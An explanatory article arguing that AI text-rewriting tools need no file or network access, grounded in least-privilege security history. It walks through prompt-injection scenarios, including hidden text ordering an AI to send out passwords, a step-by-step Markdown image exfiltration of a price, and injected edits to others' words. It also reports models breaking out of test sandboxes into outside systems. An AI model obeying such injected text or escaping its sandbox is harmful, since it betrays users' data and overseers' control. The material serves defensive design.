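# Least-privilege design for AI tools: why a text-rewriting tool needs no file access or network capability

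## What is least privilege, and where does an AI tool get its powers?

Least privilege is the computer security rule that each program and user gets only the access their job requires. For example, a backup program can copy files but cannot install software. The rule dates from the shared computers of the 1970s, and engineers now apply it to software built around large language models, the AI systems that produce text in reply to text. A rewriting tool is one of the simplest products of this kind. The user supplies a passage and an instruction such as "make this more polite", the tool passes both to a model, and the model returns a new passage. This job does not require looking through the user's files or sending messages to anyone, but the ordinary software around the model determines whether the tool can do so.

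### The rule and the reasons for it

The first written statement of least privilege comes from Multics, a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that let many people share one computer. In *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, Saltzer (1974) asked that every program and every privileged user operate "using the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job". His main reason was that programs with wide powers can affect one another in ways nobody planned. When fewer such interactions are possible, engineers can be more confident that no privilege is used improperly. Limiting privilege also reduces the harm from accidents and leaves fewer programs to audit if somebody suspects misuse. Saltzer compared the rule to the military's "need-to-know" and treated it as a guide to where to put a system's firewalls, the internal barriers that keep trouble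 in one part from spreading.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* restated the rule with two changes. It extended the rule to every user, privileged or not, and moved limiting damage to first place among the reasons. It described this damage as resulting from "an accident or error", without mentioning an attacker. But a program that an outsider has tricked, like a program with a bug, can do anything its privileges allow and nothing more.

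One of their examples was an airline where a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent can also print the passenger list for his own flights. The reservation agent may be trustworthy, but the airline withholds the list from him so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management.

Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight principles because "no one knows how to build a system without flaws". They wrote that the principles serve best as warnings, and that if a design breaks one, it needs careful review to determine whether the violation matters. Critics of least privilege include the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, who objected that limiting the damage from a flaw does not fix it.

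Two of the other principles apply directly to AI tools. The first, fail-safe defaults, means that a system denies access by default and grants only what somebody has justified. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If an engineer keeps a list of permitted operations and forgets one, a legitimate user finds that something doesn't work and complains, and the engineer fixes it. If the engineer instead keeps a list of forbidden operations and forgets one, everything still works, so the mistake may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

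Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up, repair and shutdown. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since. They also concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which is very hard to achieve with language models.

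### Capabilities and ambient authority

In computer security, a capability is a power that the surrounding software gives a program, such as reading a certain file or opening a network connection. (AI researchers often use the same word for a model's skill.) Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a capability more strictly as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use the object named on it.

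In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro use the Unix program `cat` as an example. A user wants to copy the contents of one file into another. The command shell opens both files and passes them to `cat`, which reads from the first and writes to the second. The two open files are capabilities, and they are all `cat` needs for this job. On a standard Unix system, however, `cat` also runs with the user's full authority.

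That surplus is ambient authority, which is access a program has because of the account it runs under, not because anyone granted it for the task. Miller and Shapiro give the example of Solitaire, which has to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save its state to a file. On the common operating systems they were writing about, it could also read the player's email and sell the interesting parts without breaking any of the system's rules. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens if the right person walks up to it. Because the person never chooses which authority to use, a program acting for them can open a door that nobody meant it to open.

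Like the Solitaire game, a rewriting tool on an ordinary desktop computer runs under the user's account and can open whatever the user can open, unless the developer or the operating system confines it. The model is separate from the tool, and it has none of this authority until some code turns its output into operations.

### How a model comes to act

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Other software does everything else. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own".

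The host program is the software that runs things. It sends text to the model and receives the output, and its developer can equip it with operations, called tools, that the model may request. Such a request, known as a tool call, is structured text that names the tool and supplies its inputs. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* documents an older Claude format in which the model had to write a specially formatted block of XML, a markup language. A more recent example from Anthropic consists of a tool name, `get_weather`, with a city and a temperature unit. The descriptions of the available tools are also text. According to OpenAI's guide *Function calling*, they go into the model's input and the developer pays for them by the token.

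Take a host program with a single tool, `send_email`, and a user who types Bob's address and asks for a note telling him that a delivery will be late. Anthropic and OpenAI describe essentially the same sequence:

1. The host program sends the model the user's request along with a description of `send_email`: what it does, and the address and message it takes as inputs.
2. The model returns text that includes a tool call, with the name `send_email`, Bob's address and a sentence about the delivery. No email has gone anywhere yet.
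3. The host program reads the call, finds the matching code and runs it with those inputs. Now the email goes out.
4. The host program sends the model a second request, containing the exchange so far and the result of the operation.
5. The model returns a final answer for the user, or else another tool call, in which case the host program goes back to step 3.

An agent is a model running in a loop like this one, where it chooses tool calls and receives their results, sometimes for hundreds of rounds.

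If the same request goes to a host program that defines no tools and contains no code for sending email, the model still returns text. That text may be an explanation that it cannot send anything, a draft for the user to copy, an exact imitation of a tool call, or a false report that the message is on its way. In each case the host program only displays the text, and Bob receives nothing. OpenAI's sample code has a similar fail-safe default on a small scale. It has branches for `get_weather` and `send_email`, and any other name produces an error.

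A developer can make the mistake of leaving the tools in place and switching them off for a particular request, with a setting that OpenAI describes as imitating a request without functions. This works only if someone chooses the setting correctly every time. A developer can also overlook tools that run outside the host program. Anthropic runs web searches, page fetches and code execution on its own servers once a developer enables them, so a rewriting tool could still reach the web through the model's provider even if its host program has no code for browsing.

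### Prompt injection

The model's output in step 2 depends on all the text in its input, and the user may not have written all of it. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. One of the earliest public examples was itself a rewriting task. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, passed on an experiment by Riley Goodside, who had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an order to ignore the request and reply with a taunt. GPT-3 replied with the taunt.

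Older technologies also mixed commands with content, and engineers fixed some of them. Telephone switches once took commands over the same line that carried callers' voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes the fix, a 1980s signalling standard that moved the commands to a separate channel so that whistling no longer worked. In SQL injection, a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's text as data that the database engine never interprets as a command.

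Nobody has found the equivalent for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this is difficult because the models only predict the next token and do not distinguish instructions from data. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, or mark the data as data. David C sees these measures as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. They make an attack less likely to succeed, but he thinks they may never eliminate the problem.

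Research on models' internal activity supports him. Chat models do receive labels that mark each stretch of text as coming from the user, a tool or the model. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained classifiers to recognise the traces these labels leave in a model's internal activity. They used identical passages under different labels so that the classifiers could not rely on style. When they then labelled text that sounded like a user as tool output, the classifiers still identified it mostly as user text. In the models they tested, sounding like the user mattered more than the label.

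A rewriting tool can also make the opposite mistake, treating the user's own words as part of the text, even with no attacker present. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) gave 20 models 300 editing requests in which a user pastes a text and then types a casual remark on the next line. Every model sometimes worked the remark into the edited version. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 19% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 29% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 32%. In one case, the user pasted a technical question and remarked on having barely slept, and the model added a line about a sleepless night to the question.

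Putting markers around the pasted text cut those three rates to 2%, 3% and 12%. Adding an instruction to leave out everything outside the markers cut all three to zero, though one smaller model, Mistral Small 3.2, still failed 12% of the time. Developers of rewriting tools should use markers. However, the remarks in the test were harmless and asked for nothing, while an attacker writes text to be obeyed and can reword it after every failure.

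Suppose a user receives a curt email from a supplier and wants to pass a gentler version on to a colleague. The user pastes the email into an AI tool and types "make this more polite". Somebody has hidden a line in the email, in white text on a white background, that tells any AI system reading it to find the user's passwords and send them to an outside address. The user cannot see the line but pastes it along with the rest, so the model receives both instructions in a single stream of text.

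Suppose the model follows the email's instruction instead of the user's. If the host program has tools for reading files and sending email, the model can output one tool call that opens the password file and another that emails its contents out. In tests by Ye and colleagues, agents with tools of this kind sent private files to outside servers. The host program could check each call, as complete mediation requires, but nothing in the call reliably shows whether the user or the email prompted it. If the host program has no tools and only displays the output as plain text, following the same instruction only puts text on a screen, and that text can't reveal the passwords because they were never in the model's input.

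## What does a text-rewriting tool need in order to work?

To make the supplier's email more polite, a tool needs only the email, the instruction, a model and a way to return the new version. Google built a feature for its Chrome browser that comes close to this minimum.

### A working example of the minimum

The Rewriter API (application programming interface) is a set of functions that the browser offers to web pages. A page with a text box can use it to have the browser rewrite what the user has typed. Google (2025) suggests using it to make a short email sound more polite and formal, or to help customers remove toxic language from their reviews.

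The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, *Writing Assistance APIs*, defines a rewriting function that takes one string of text and returns another. A web page can choose among three tones (unchanged, more formal or more casual), three lengths and three formats. It can also name the languages involved and add background, for example that the text is an email to acquaintances about an upcoming event. The remaining options cancel a request or track the model's download. There is no field for a file name, a web address or a tool.

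Most of the instruction is therefore a choice from a short list of options. People often want something that isn't on the list, and the background field partly makes up for this. In one of Google's examples, a page uses the field to ask for constructive wording. The Community Group tells browser makers not to let the background text turn rewriting into some other task, but they can only try, because the result depends on how the model behaves. However, typing a file's location into the field never opens the file, whatever the model does.

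Google has since deprecated the API, meaning that it discourages its use and may remove it. Google's *Writer / Rewriter API Playground*, a demonstration page, now carries a warning not to build new features on the API. Websites had been able to use the API through a trial. When Bogadi (2025) asked to extend the trial in *Intend to Extend Experiment*, she cited low adoption, poor support for languages other than English and doubts about the quality of the output.

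None of these problems comes from the lack of file or web access, but the short menu may have put some developers off. Denicola (2025) reported in *Intent to Experiment* that some wanted to write their own prompts instead. Chrome now has a separate Prompt API for that, which Google's *Built-in AI APIs* lists as available to web pages from version 148. A rewriting tool can also accept free-form instructions, since an instruction is only another string.

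### What the job does not require

The table shows the same test applied to powers a developer might be tempted to add. The tool's basic job is to reword a passage the user has already chosen.

| Power | Does the job require it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the selected text | Yes | The model can only rewrite text that is in its input |
| Receive the instruction | Yes | A typed sentence or a menu choice is enough |
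| Run a model | Yes | The model can run on the user's device or on a provider's servers |
| Return one string | Yes | The user needs to see the new version |
| Read files | No | The editor already has the document open, and the user can type in any background |
| Write files | No | The editor inserts the new text and saves the document |
| Browse the web | No | A change of tone adds no facts, so there is nothing to look up |
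| Read clipboard history | No | A selection or a single paste supplies the passage |
| Read other browser tabs | No | The passage is in one tab |
| Run commands | No | The result is text to read, and ordinary code in the host program can count its words |
| Remember earlier sessions | No | Each request contains everything the model needs, and the host program can store a preferred tone as a setting |

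File access is the most tempting capability to add, because good wording can depend on background. How politely to answer a supplier may depend on whether the two companies have worked together for ten years or fell out last month. A tool that could search the user's mail might find this history. Without that access, the user can type a sentence of background in a few seconds. For some jobs the typing becomes a burden, which is a case for granting more access.

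A rewriting tool can seem to have a memory when it doesn't. A page that uses Chrome's API first creates a "rewriter" and can then pass it any number of texts. According to the Chrome built-in AI team's *Writing Assistance APIs Explainer* (2024), these texts do not build on one another. The model and settings stay loaded between texts because language models typically take up several gigabytes, and reloading one for every request would be wasteful.

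The Community Group also forbids browser makers from training models on what users enter, or storing it where a model could access it later, because this might expose a user's activity on one website to another. An ordinary rewriting tool with a memory would carry a similar risk. Even without an attacker, a detail from a letter to a lawyer could appear in a later email to a supplier.

### The model, the component and the host program

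When people say that "the AI" can read their documents, they may mean the model, the host program, or the rewriting component, which is the part of the host program that sends the passage and the instruction to the model and receives the result. In a small stand-alone tool, this component is nearly the whole program. In a word processor, it is one of hundreds of features, and the word processor can open and print files without it.

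Suppose the user has saved the supplier's email as a document:

1. The user opens the document in a word processor, selects a paragraph and asks for a more polite version.
2. The word processor copies that paragraph and gives it to the rewriting component.
3. The component combines the paragraph with the instruction and sends both to the model.
4. The model produces a new paragraph, and the component hands it to the word processor.
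5. The word processor shows the new paragraph beside the old one. If the user accepts it, the word processor makes the replacement and later saves the document.

Only the word processor has opened or saved a file. It needed that ability anyway, and the user already relied on it for this. The component and the model have handled one paragraph and need no way to find the rest of the document.

The host program also decides how much text to send to the model, and a developer can easily let it send too much. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which advises journalists on protecting sensitive material, warns that AI features built into existing software can expose the text of an entire Google Doc with one click. A journalist who wants one sentence softened has no reason to send the model the names of sources that appear three pages later.

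If the model runs on a provider's servers, the host program needs one network connection, to that provider, to send the passage and receive the new version. The model itself doesn't need a network tool, because the passage is already in its input and the provider's software sends back its output. The provider still receives the passage, even if the model has no tools.

Once a model is on the user's device, rewriting needs no network connection. Chrome downloads its on-device model, Gemini Nano, the first time any website uses one of the browser's AI functions. Google requires at least 22 GB of free disk space and either a graphics processor with more than 4 GB of memory or a computer with 16 GB of memory and four processor cores. The browser still goes online to update the model, but the rewriting component doesn't need network access for this.

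However, a developer who needs the text to stay on the device should check whether the particular browser runs the model locally. The Community Group lets browser makers run the same API on a cloud model, and the Chrome team had not decided whether to let web pages find out which kind of model they were using.

Even when a model runs locally, the software around it may collect far more than one passage. Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, point out that running a model on the device determines only where the computation happens. Their example is a meeting assistant that never contacts a server but combines the user's calendar, email and drafts. They argue against extending a finding about one component to the whole product.

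In Chrome's API, for example, the rewriting component cannot send the passage to an arbitrary third party, but the web page that called it can, because web pages have their own ways of sending data. The component's limits therefore give little protection to a user who types a confidential letter into an untrustworthy page. A developer who wants the whole tool to follow least privilege has to restrict the host program as well, or put the component inside a program the user already trusts with the text.

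### How products get hold of the text

The passage has to get from the user's document to the tool, and products differ widely in how much access they take to do this. Copying and pasting requires the least. Sensory Writeable, a small Mac program that comments on a user's writing, has no connection to the user's documents. The user pastes in a passage, reads the comments in a separate pane and decides what to change in the original. A rewriting tool could work the same way, with a few extra keystrokes each time.

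Apple's Writing Tools save the user those keystrokes. The user selects text in almost any program, opens a menu and clicks Rewrite or a tone such as Friendly or Professional, or types a description of the change, according to Apple's *Use Writing Tools to write, improve, and summarize content on Mac*. For programs that display text in their own way, Apple's *Get started with Writing Tools* (2024) gives sample code in which the program puts the selected text on the pasteboard, the system's clipboard, and reads the result back from it. The program that has the document open therefore controls what leaves the document and what comes back. In the writing program Ulysses, for example, the user sees a suggested replacement and must click "Replace" before the text changes, as Ulysses' *Writing Tools* explains.

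The user has a harder time telling whether the passage stays on the Mac. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) examines how Apple's software routes such requests. A program's request goes first to a background process on the Mac. If the local models cannot handle that type of request, a second background process sends it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for AI. This second process opens the connection, so neither the model nor the program with the document has to.

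On macOS 15.4, the researchers found that Rewrite and the tone buttons used a local model, while summaries and custom instructions went to Apple's servers. Clicking "Friendly" would therefore have kept the supplier's email on the Mac, while typing "make this more polite" would have sent it to Apple. Users were not told which model was used and had no setting to allow only local models. Apple says its servers do not keep the data after answering, and it lets users export a report of the requests their Mac has sent. Apple has released newer versions of macOS since those tests, so which features use the local model may have changed.

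Apple can do all this without asking for special access because it makes the operating system. Other developers have to ask, and some need broad access. For example, to put a rewrite button beside every text box on every website, a browser extension (a small program that a user adds to a browser) has to run its own code on every page. Chrome warns the user that such an extension can read and change their data on all websites, which include webmail and online banking, even though each rewrite involves only one passage on one page. Even if the extension uses an on-device model that receives only the chosen passages, the extension itself can still read the user's bank statement.

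Chrome offers developers narrower permissions. One of these, `activeTab`, gives an extension access to the current tab when the user clicks on the extension. The access lasts until the user closes the tab or moves to another site, and during that time the extension can read the whole page. An extension that adds a command to the right-click menu needs even less access, because Chrome passes it the selected text along with the click. It can show the rewritten text in its own small window, and the user can paste it into the page.

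Desktop tools that work across all programs raise the same issue on a larger scale. On a Mac, such a tool typically asks for the Accessibility permission, which exists for screen readers and other aids for disabled people. The permission lets a program read text in other programs' windows, click their buttons and type into them. A rewriting tool uses it to read the selected text and replace it with the new version. But the permission covers every program on the computer and lasts until the user turns it off.

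On macOS, a text-rewriting tool can also work with less access by using the Services menu, which lets a user send selected text to another program and get a replacement back. The tool receives text only when the user chooses its command, and it never needs to read the contents of another program's window. The menu is a little slower to use than a button that floats beside the text, and it works only in programs that support it.

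Apple has been moving its rewriting features into Siri, an assistant with much wider access. 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 beta 2 includes Write with Siri* (2026) reported that the June test version of the iPhone's software dropped the Writing Tools panel, which had Friendly and Professional buttons. Users now ask Siri for the change they want. Apple advertises that Siri can also send messages and find a photo from years ago, but making a paragraph more polite requires neither ability.

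## Why can a power that was never granted not be abused?

The hidden line in the supplier's email cannot make a text-only tool steal passwords, because the host program has no code for opening the password file or sending it anywhere. The same is true of any other power the host program has no code for.

### The argument

Let G be the set of operations that the host program will carry out for the model. Let E(G) be every effect that those operations can bring about, including effects that pass through other programs. The argument then runs as follows:

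1. The model outputs some text.
2. If the text triggers an operation in G, the host program runs it, and by definition the effects belong to E(G).
3. If the text triggers nothing in G, no operation runs.
4. The same is true of the next output and every later one, so all the effects stay inside E(G).

None of these steps depends on the model's training or on what the attacker wrote.

E(G) can be much larger than G. Suppose the host program lets the model save files in one folder, and a separate backup program copies that folder to a public website every night. The model can then publish files, although nobody gave it an operation for publishing. Miller and Shapiro call the direct right "permission" and the full range of effects "authority". In their example, Bob has no permission to read a system file, but he has the authority to read it if Alice can open the file and sends him copies. Karp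 gives another example in a mailing-list discussion (Nicol, Karp and Miller, 2026), in which someone who may call a service that updates a database has the authority to make that update. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of both terms.

To work out E(G) exactly, an engineer would have to predict what every program in the chain will do. Earlier security research avoided this by cautiously assuming that any program might do anything its permissions allow, which gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Miller and Shapiro criticise this approach for ignoring programs written to limit access, whose known behaviour can turn a "maybe" into a "no". The cautious assumption still suits the language model itself, because an engineer who can't predict the model's output can rely on the "no".

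For a rewriting tool, G contains one operation, returning one string. If the host program displays the string as plain text, E(G) is the set of possible strings. Some are rude or false, and some contain the user's password, but the model has no information about which ones do. If two computers differ only in their password files, the tool returns the same text on both when given the same passage, instruction and random choices, so the text can't reveal anything about the file. The model might output "password123", which is the right password for some users, but it would be just as likely to output it for everyone else.

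### What the argument assumes

The argument fails if G omits anything the model can trigger. The host program therefore needs complete mediation, which means checking every operation. A web search that runs on the model provider's servers belongs in G even if the developer has forgotten about it.

The rewriting component must also have no ambient authority. An attacker who finds a bug in its code may be able to take it over with a specially crafted text and then do whatever the component's account allows, including things that nobody put in G. Some designs make ambient authority unavoidable. Miller and Shapiro contrast `cat` with the copying program `cp`, which receives file names instead of open files. To open whatever the user might name, `cp` needs access to all of the user's files. A rewriting component that receives a document's name instead of its text has the same problem.

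Finally, the sandbox, the enforced boundary on what a running program can reach, must have no flaws, but real sandboxes do have them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts. The models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

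Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The developers were wrong about G, and telling the models they had no access did not remove that access.

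The agents in these incidents had hacking tasks and the means to carry them out, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a rewriting tool's sandbox would fail. A model whose output only appears on a screen has far fewer ways to look for a flaw in its sandbox.

Miller and Shapiro also leave out covert channels, which leak information through something nobody meant for communication. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes how a program can signal to an observer, perhaps very slowly, by affecting the computer's performance. A rewriting component could in principle leak the passage this way, but it could not leak a password file that it never received.

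### The supplier's email in three configurations

Assume the worst, that the model obeys the hidden line completely. What the attacker gains depends on the tool's powers.

If the tool can only return text, the attacker can choose the words on the user's screen but learns nothing about the passwords. He could have put most of those words in the email, although the user may be less suspicious of text that comes from a tool.

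If the tool can read files as well as return text, the model can request the password file, the host program adds its contents to the model's input, and the model can copy the passwords into its answer. The attacker still can't collect them himself, but they are now in a text that the user is about to send to a colleague. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider has received them too. A patient attacker would ask for something less conspicuous. For example, the supplier might want to know the highest price the user's company will pay, and the model could work that figure into a polite sentence. If the user later sends the text to the supplier, the supplier learns the figure unless someone notices it first.

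**Text, file reading and network access.** The model reads the file, sends it to the attacker's address, and returns a polite email. The user sees nothing wrong and doesn't have to forward anything for the attack to work. If the host program also passes the server's replies back to the model, the attacker can read what he has received and request more.

In the system card it published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic calls prompt injection especially dangerous when a model can both access private data and take actions for the user. Removing either power prevents the automatic theft of that data. A tool with network access but no file access could send out only the passage it is rewriting and whatever it can reach over the network, which on an office computer may include internal company pages.

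### Repeated attempts

A developer could instead leave all the powers in place and rely on training or a filter to stop attacks. Suppose this defence fails with probability p each time. It holds once with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, it holds n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success for the attacker is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Reducing the chance per attempt to 0.1% lowers that to about 10%, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts is back to about 63%.

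Real attempts are not independent. The table compares the formula with published tests of prompt injection. The figures for 15 attempts and the coding test come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. The figures for Opus 4.5, an older model, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | Success rate for one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured result |
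|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success every time, mainly because some targets are easier than others. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success against half the targets and no chance against the other half. The average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on each target, the attacker has succeeded against only about 43% of them, instead of the 63% the formula predicts. The coding test shows this clustering. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and about 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded, all in 13 scenarios.

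Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. He can learn from each failure, so p rises as he continues. Once he has a text that works, he can use it against many people. Anthropic notes that a single text on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it. But repeated attempts also make it more likely that someone detects him.

Developers are reducing p. On Opus 5's coding test, a filter that inspects incoming text cut the rate from 0.56% to 0.18% and the number of vulnerable scenarios from 13 to 4. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). But even a measured rate of zero covers only the attacks the testers tried. In one test of computer use, Opus 4.5 with extended time to reason withstood all the attacks, even after 200 attempts, and Anthropic responded by planning stronger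 ones.

An attacker can't get the passwords through the text-only tool, however many times they try, as long as the argument's assumptions hold. Those assumptions can fail too, but they concern ordinary software, which engineers can inspect. If engineers find that a check is missing and add it, the fix works for every text an attacker might write.

### Bernstein's objection

Daniel J. Bernstein wrote qmail, a widely used mail server program, and in 1997 offered $500 to the first person to find a security hole in it. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) called least privilege "fundamentally wrong". He conceded that it might reduce the damage from some holes, but said it "almost never fixes the holes". He wanted programmers to reduce the amount of trusted code instead, meaning any code in which a bug could violate the user's security requirements. Untrusted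 code cannot violate those requirements, whatever it does.

Bernstein's main example is the "DNS helper" in Netscape, an early web browser. The helper was a small program that looked up the numerical address for a website's name. In 1996, researchers confined it so that it could not access the local disk. It didn't need the disk, so this was a textbook case of least privilege. But a bug in its lookup code still let an attacker take over the helper, change every address it gave the browser from then on, and steal the user's web connections. Bernstein pointed out that bugs in the helper needed fixing just as much after the confinement as before.

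He also criticized his own work. He had split qmail into programs with separate accounts and had boasted that an intruder who took over several of them still couldn't take over the system. By 2007 he considered this irrelevant, because an intruder who controlled the program for outgoing mail could steal or corrupt all of that mail, which was already a disaster for the users. He credited qmail's security record to its having few bugs.

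The objection applies to many AI products. An email assistant without file access can still do serious harm with email. Withholding a power helps little if the remaining powers are enough to do the harm the user cares about.

Bernstein's own solution also involves withholding powers, but it goes further. In 2003, a researcher found a bug in Sendmail, a rival mail server, in the code that extracts an address from the header of a message. An attacker could take complete control of the server by sending it an email. Bernstein proposed running this code under two rules:

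- The code can see nothing of the rest of the system except this one message.
- The code can affect the rest of the system only by printing one string determined by that message.

An attacker who takes over the code can now make it print any address he likes. He could already do that by writing a different address in his message, so the bug, though still there, no longer matters to security.

Bernstein applied the same idea to `jpegtopnm`, a program that converts a compressed JPEG into an uncompressed image. He described a sandbox in which the program can only read the JPEG, write the new image and use a limited amount of memory. An attacker who hijacks the program with a malicious JPEG can make it produce any picture, but could have done the same by sending a JPEG of that picture. Ariel Berkman followed Bernstein's suggestions and rebuilt an entire image viewer as a series of small filters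 that can each be confined this way.

Bernstein assumed that the processor does not leak secrets from one program to another, though he called this assumption debatable. He also assumed that the user is content to let whoever supplies the JPEG control the resulting picture.

### When a rewriting tool meets the stricter standard

A text-only rewriting tool is structured almost like the address-extraction code. The main difference is that it takes an instruction as well as a text. Whether it meets Bernstein's standard depends on who wrote the text and what the user expects of the result.

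If the user wrote the whole passage, the tool easily meets the standard because no outsider influences the output. It also meets the standard if the user pastes in the supplier's email and treats the result as the supplier's words, because the supplier could have written anything anyway.

The standard is harder to meet if the user relies on the rewrite to mean the same as the email he read. A hidden line in the supplier's email could change a delivery date in the rewrite. If the supplier had written the false date openly, the user would have seen it in the original. The hidden line lets the supplier control something the user thinks he has already checked.

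The tool fails when one text combines several people's material. Suppose a manager collects comments on an employee from five colleagues, pastes them in together and asks for a more polite version. One colleague has hidden an instruction to weaken everyone else's praise. If the model follows it, that colleague has altered what the other four said, even though the tool has no file or network access. The DNS helper had the same problem, because it also handled data from many sources without protecting them from one another.

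Secrets can leak in the same way. A user who wants help replying to a supplier might paste in the supplier's email and an internal note about the highest acceptable price. The model then has the price in its input, and the email can influence the reply that the supplier will read.

Bernstein's remedy is to keep material from different sources apart for as long as possible. A mail program, for example, can process each message's subject line separately and combine them only when it displays the list. The manager's tool could likewise send each colleague's comments to the model in a separate request and combine the results with ordinary code. The dishonest colleague could then spoil only his own comments.

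This protection works only if nothing carries over between requests. Lampson concluded in 1973 that a confined program must be memoryless, and that a program is confined if it makes no calls on any other program. A model without tools or memory satisfies both conditions. If the tool retains earlier texts, any of them can influence the next result.

Separate requests have drawbacks, too. The model can't remove repetition between two colleagues' comments or give them a consistent tone if it processes them separately. The host program also needs a record of who wrote which part, and pasted text usually doesn't include one.

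### Replies to Bernstein

Many programmers thought Bernstein had undervalued damage limitation. *Review of qmail's author retrospective on writing code free of security bugs* (2025) agrees with much of his paper but points out that, although the bug needs fixing either way, an attacker who crashes an online shop does less harm than one who steals its customers' names, addresses and credit card details. Colyer (2018), who summarised the paper on his blog, accepted its overall argument but was unsure about its claim that least privilege brings no progress towards a secure system.

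Readers of Schneier on Security debated the point in the comments on *Thoughts on the Security of qmail* (2007). One replied that programmers can never know that their code is perfect, so they should limit what it can reach. Several noted that Bernstein's JPEG sandbox itself looks like least privilege. Another defended Bernstein's distinction, arguing that untrusted code can't violate the user's security at all, while code running under least privilege can still violate it "a bit".

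That reader's distinction is correct, but it is one of degree. An engineer who keeps removing powers from a program that handles one source ends up with Bernstein's sandbox. The DNS helper's engineers removed fewer powers, and a program that has to look up addresses for the whole browser could not have become such a sandbox without a redesign. In *Quelques pensées de Bernstein sur la sécurité*, Bortzmeyer (2010) accused Bernstein of intellectual dishonesty, partly for ignoring other secure mail servers, but he too endorsed code with limited inputs and outputs and no access to the system. He compared it to programming languages such as Haskell, in which code cannot have side effects by default.

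The later history of qmail supports both sides. In 2005, Georgi Guninski reported three flaws in it. Bernstein denied that they were a problem, arguing that nobody gives the program that receives mail the gigabytes of memory an attack would need. Fifteen years later the flaws were still in the code, and *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020), by the security company Qualys, reported that they also affected the program that delivers mail to local users. By sending an enormous message, an attacker could run commands as any user except root (the account with full control of the machine) and a few system accounts.

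Withholding root therefore limited the damage, but the attacker could still reach ordinary users' mail and files, as Bernstein had warned. He replied that he ran every part of qmail under a memory limit and recommended that others do the same. According to Qualys' follow-up message, he blamed the operating system's startup scripts, not qmail.

His own JPEG sandbox includes a memory limit. Such a limit had kept a known bug in qmail's receiving program harmless for 15 years. Every qmail package that Qualys examined limited that program's memory, but none limited the delivery program's.

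## What can still go wrong when the tool can only return text?

A model without tools can only show words to the user if the host program displays its output as plain text. Many host programs turn the output into headings, links and pictures, and loading a picture can make the user's computer contact the internet. Text can also do harm without a network connection, because people act on it and other programs read it.

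### How a picture carries data out

Language models often format their answers in Markdown, a notation in which asterisks produce bold type. An image in Markdown consists of an exclamation mark, a description in square brackets and a web address in parentheses. The text doesn't contain the picture, so the program displaying the answer has to fetch it from that address.

Suppose a user pastes a supplier's email into a rewriting tool, along with an internal note saying the company would pay up to £21,000, and asks for a polite reply. The tool has no file access and no web tool, but it displays Markdown.

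1. A hidden line in the email asks the model to end its answer with an image. The image's address should be on the supplier's website and end with the highest price in the text.
2. The model returns a polite reply and one line of Markdown. The supplier has received nothing yet.
3. The host program formats the answer for display and comes to the image.
4. To draw the image, the program sends a request to the supplier's server. The request contains the whole address, including "21000".
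5. The server records the request and sends back a transparent picture one pixel wide. The user sees only the polite reply.

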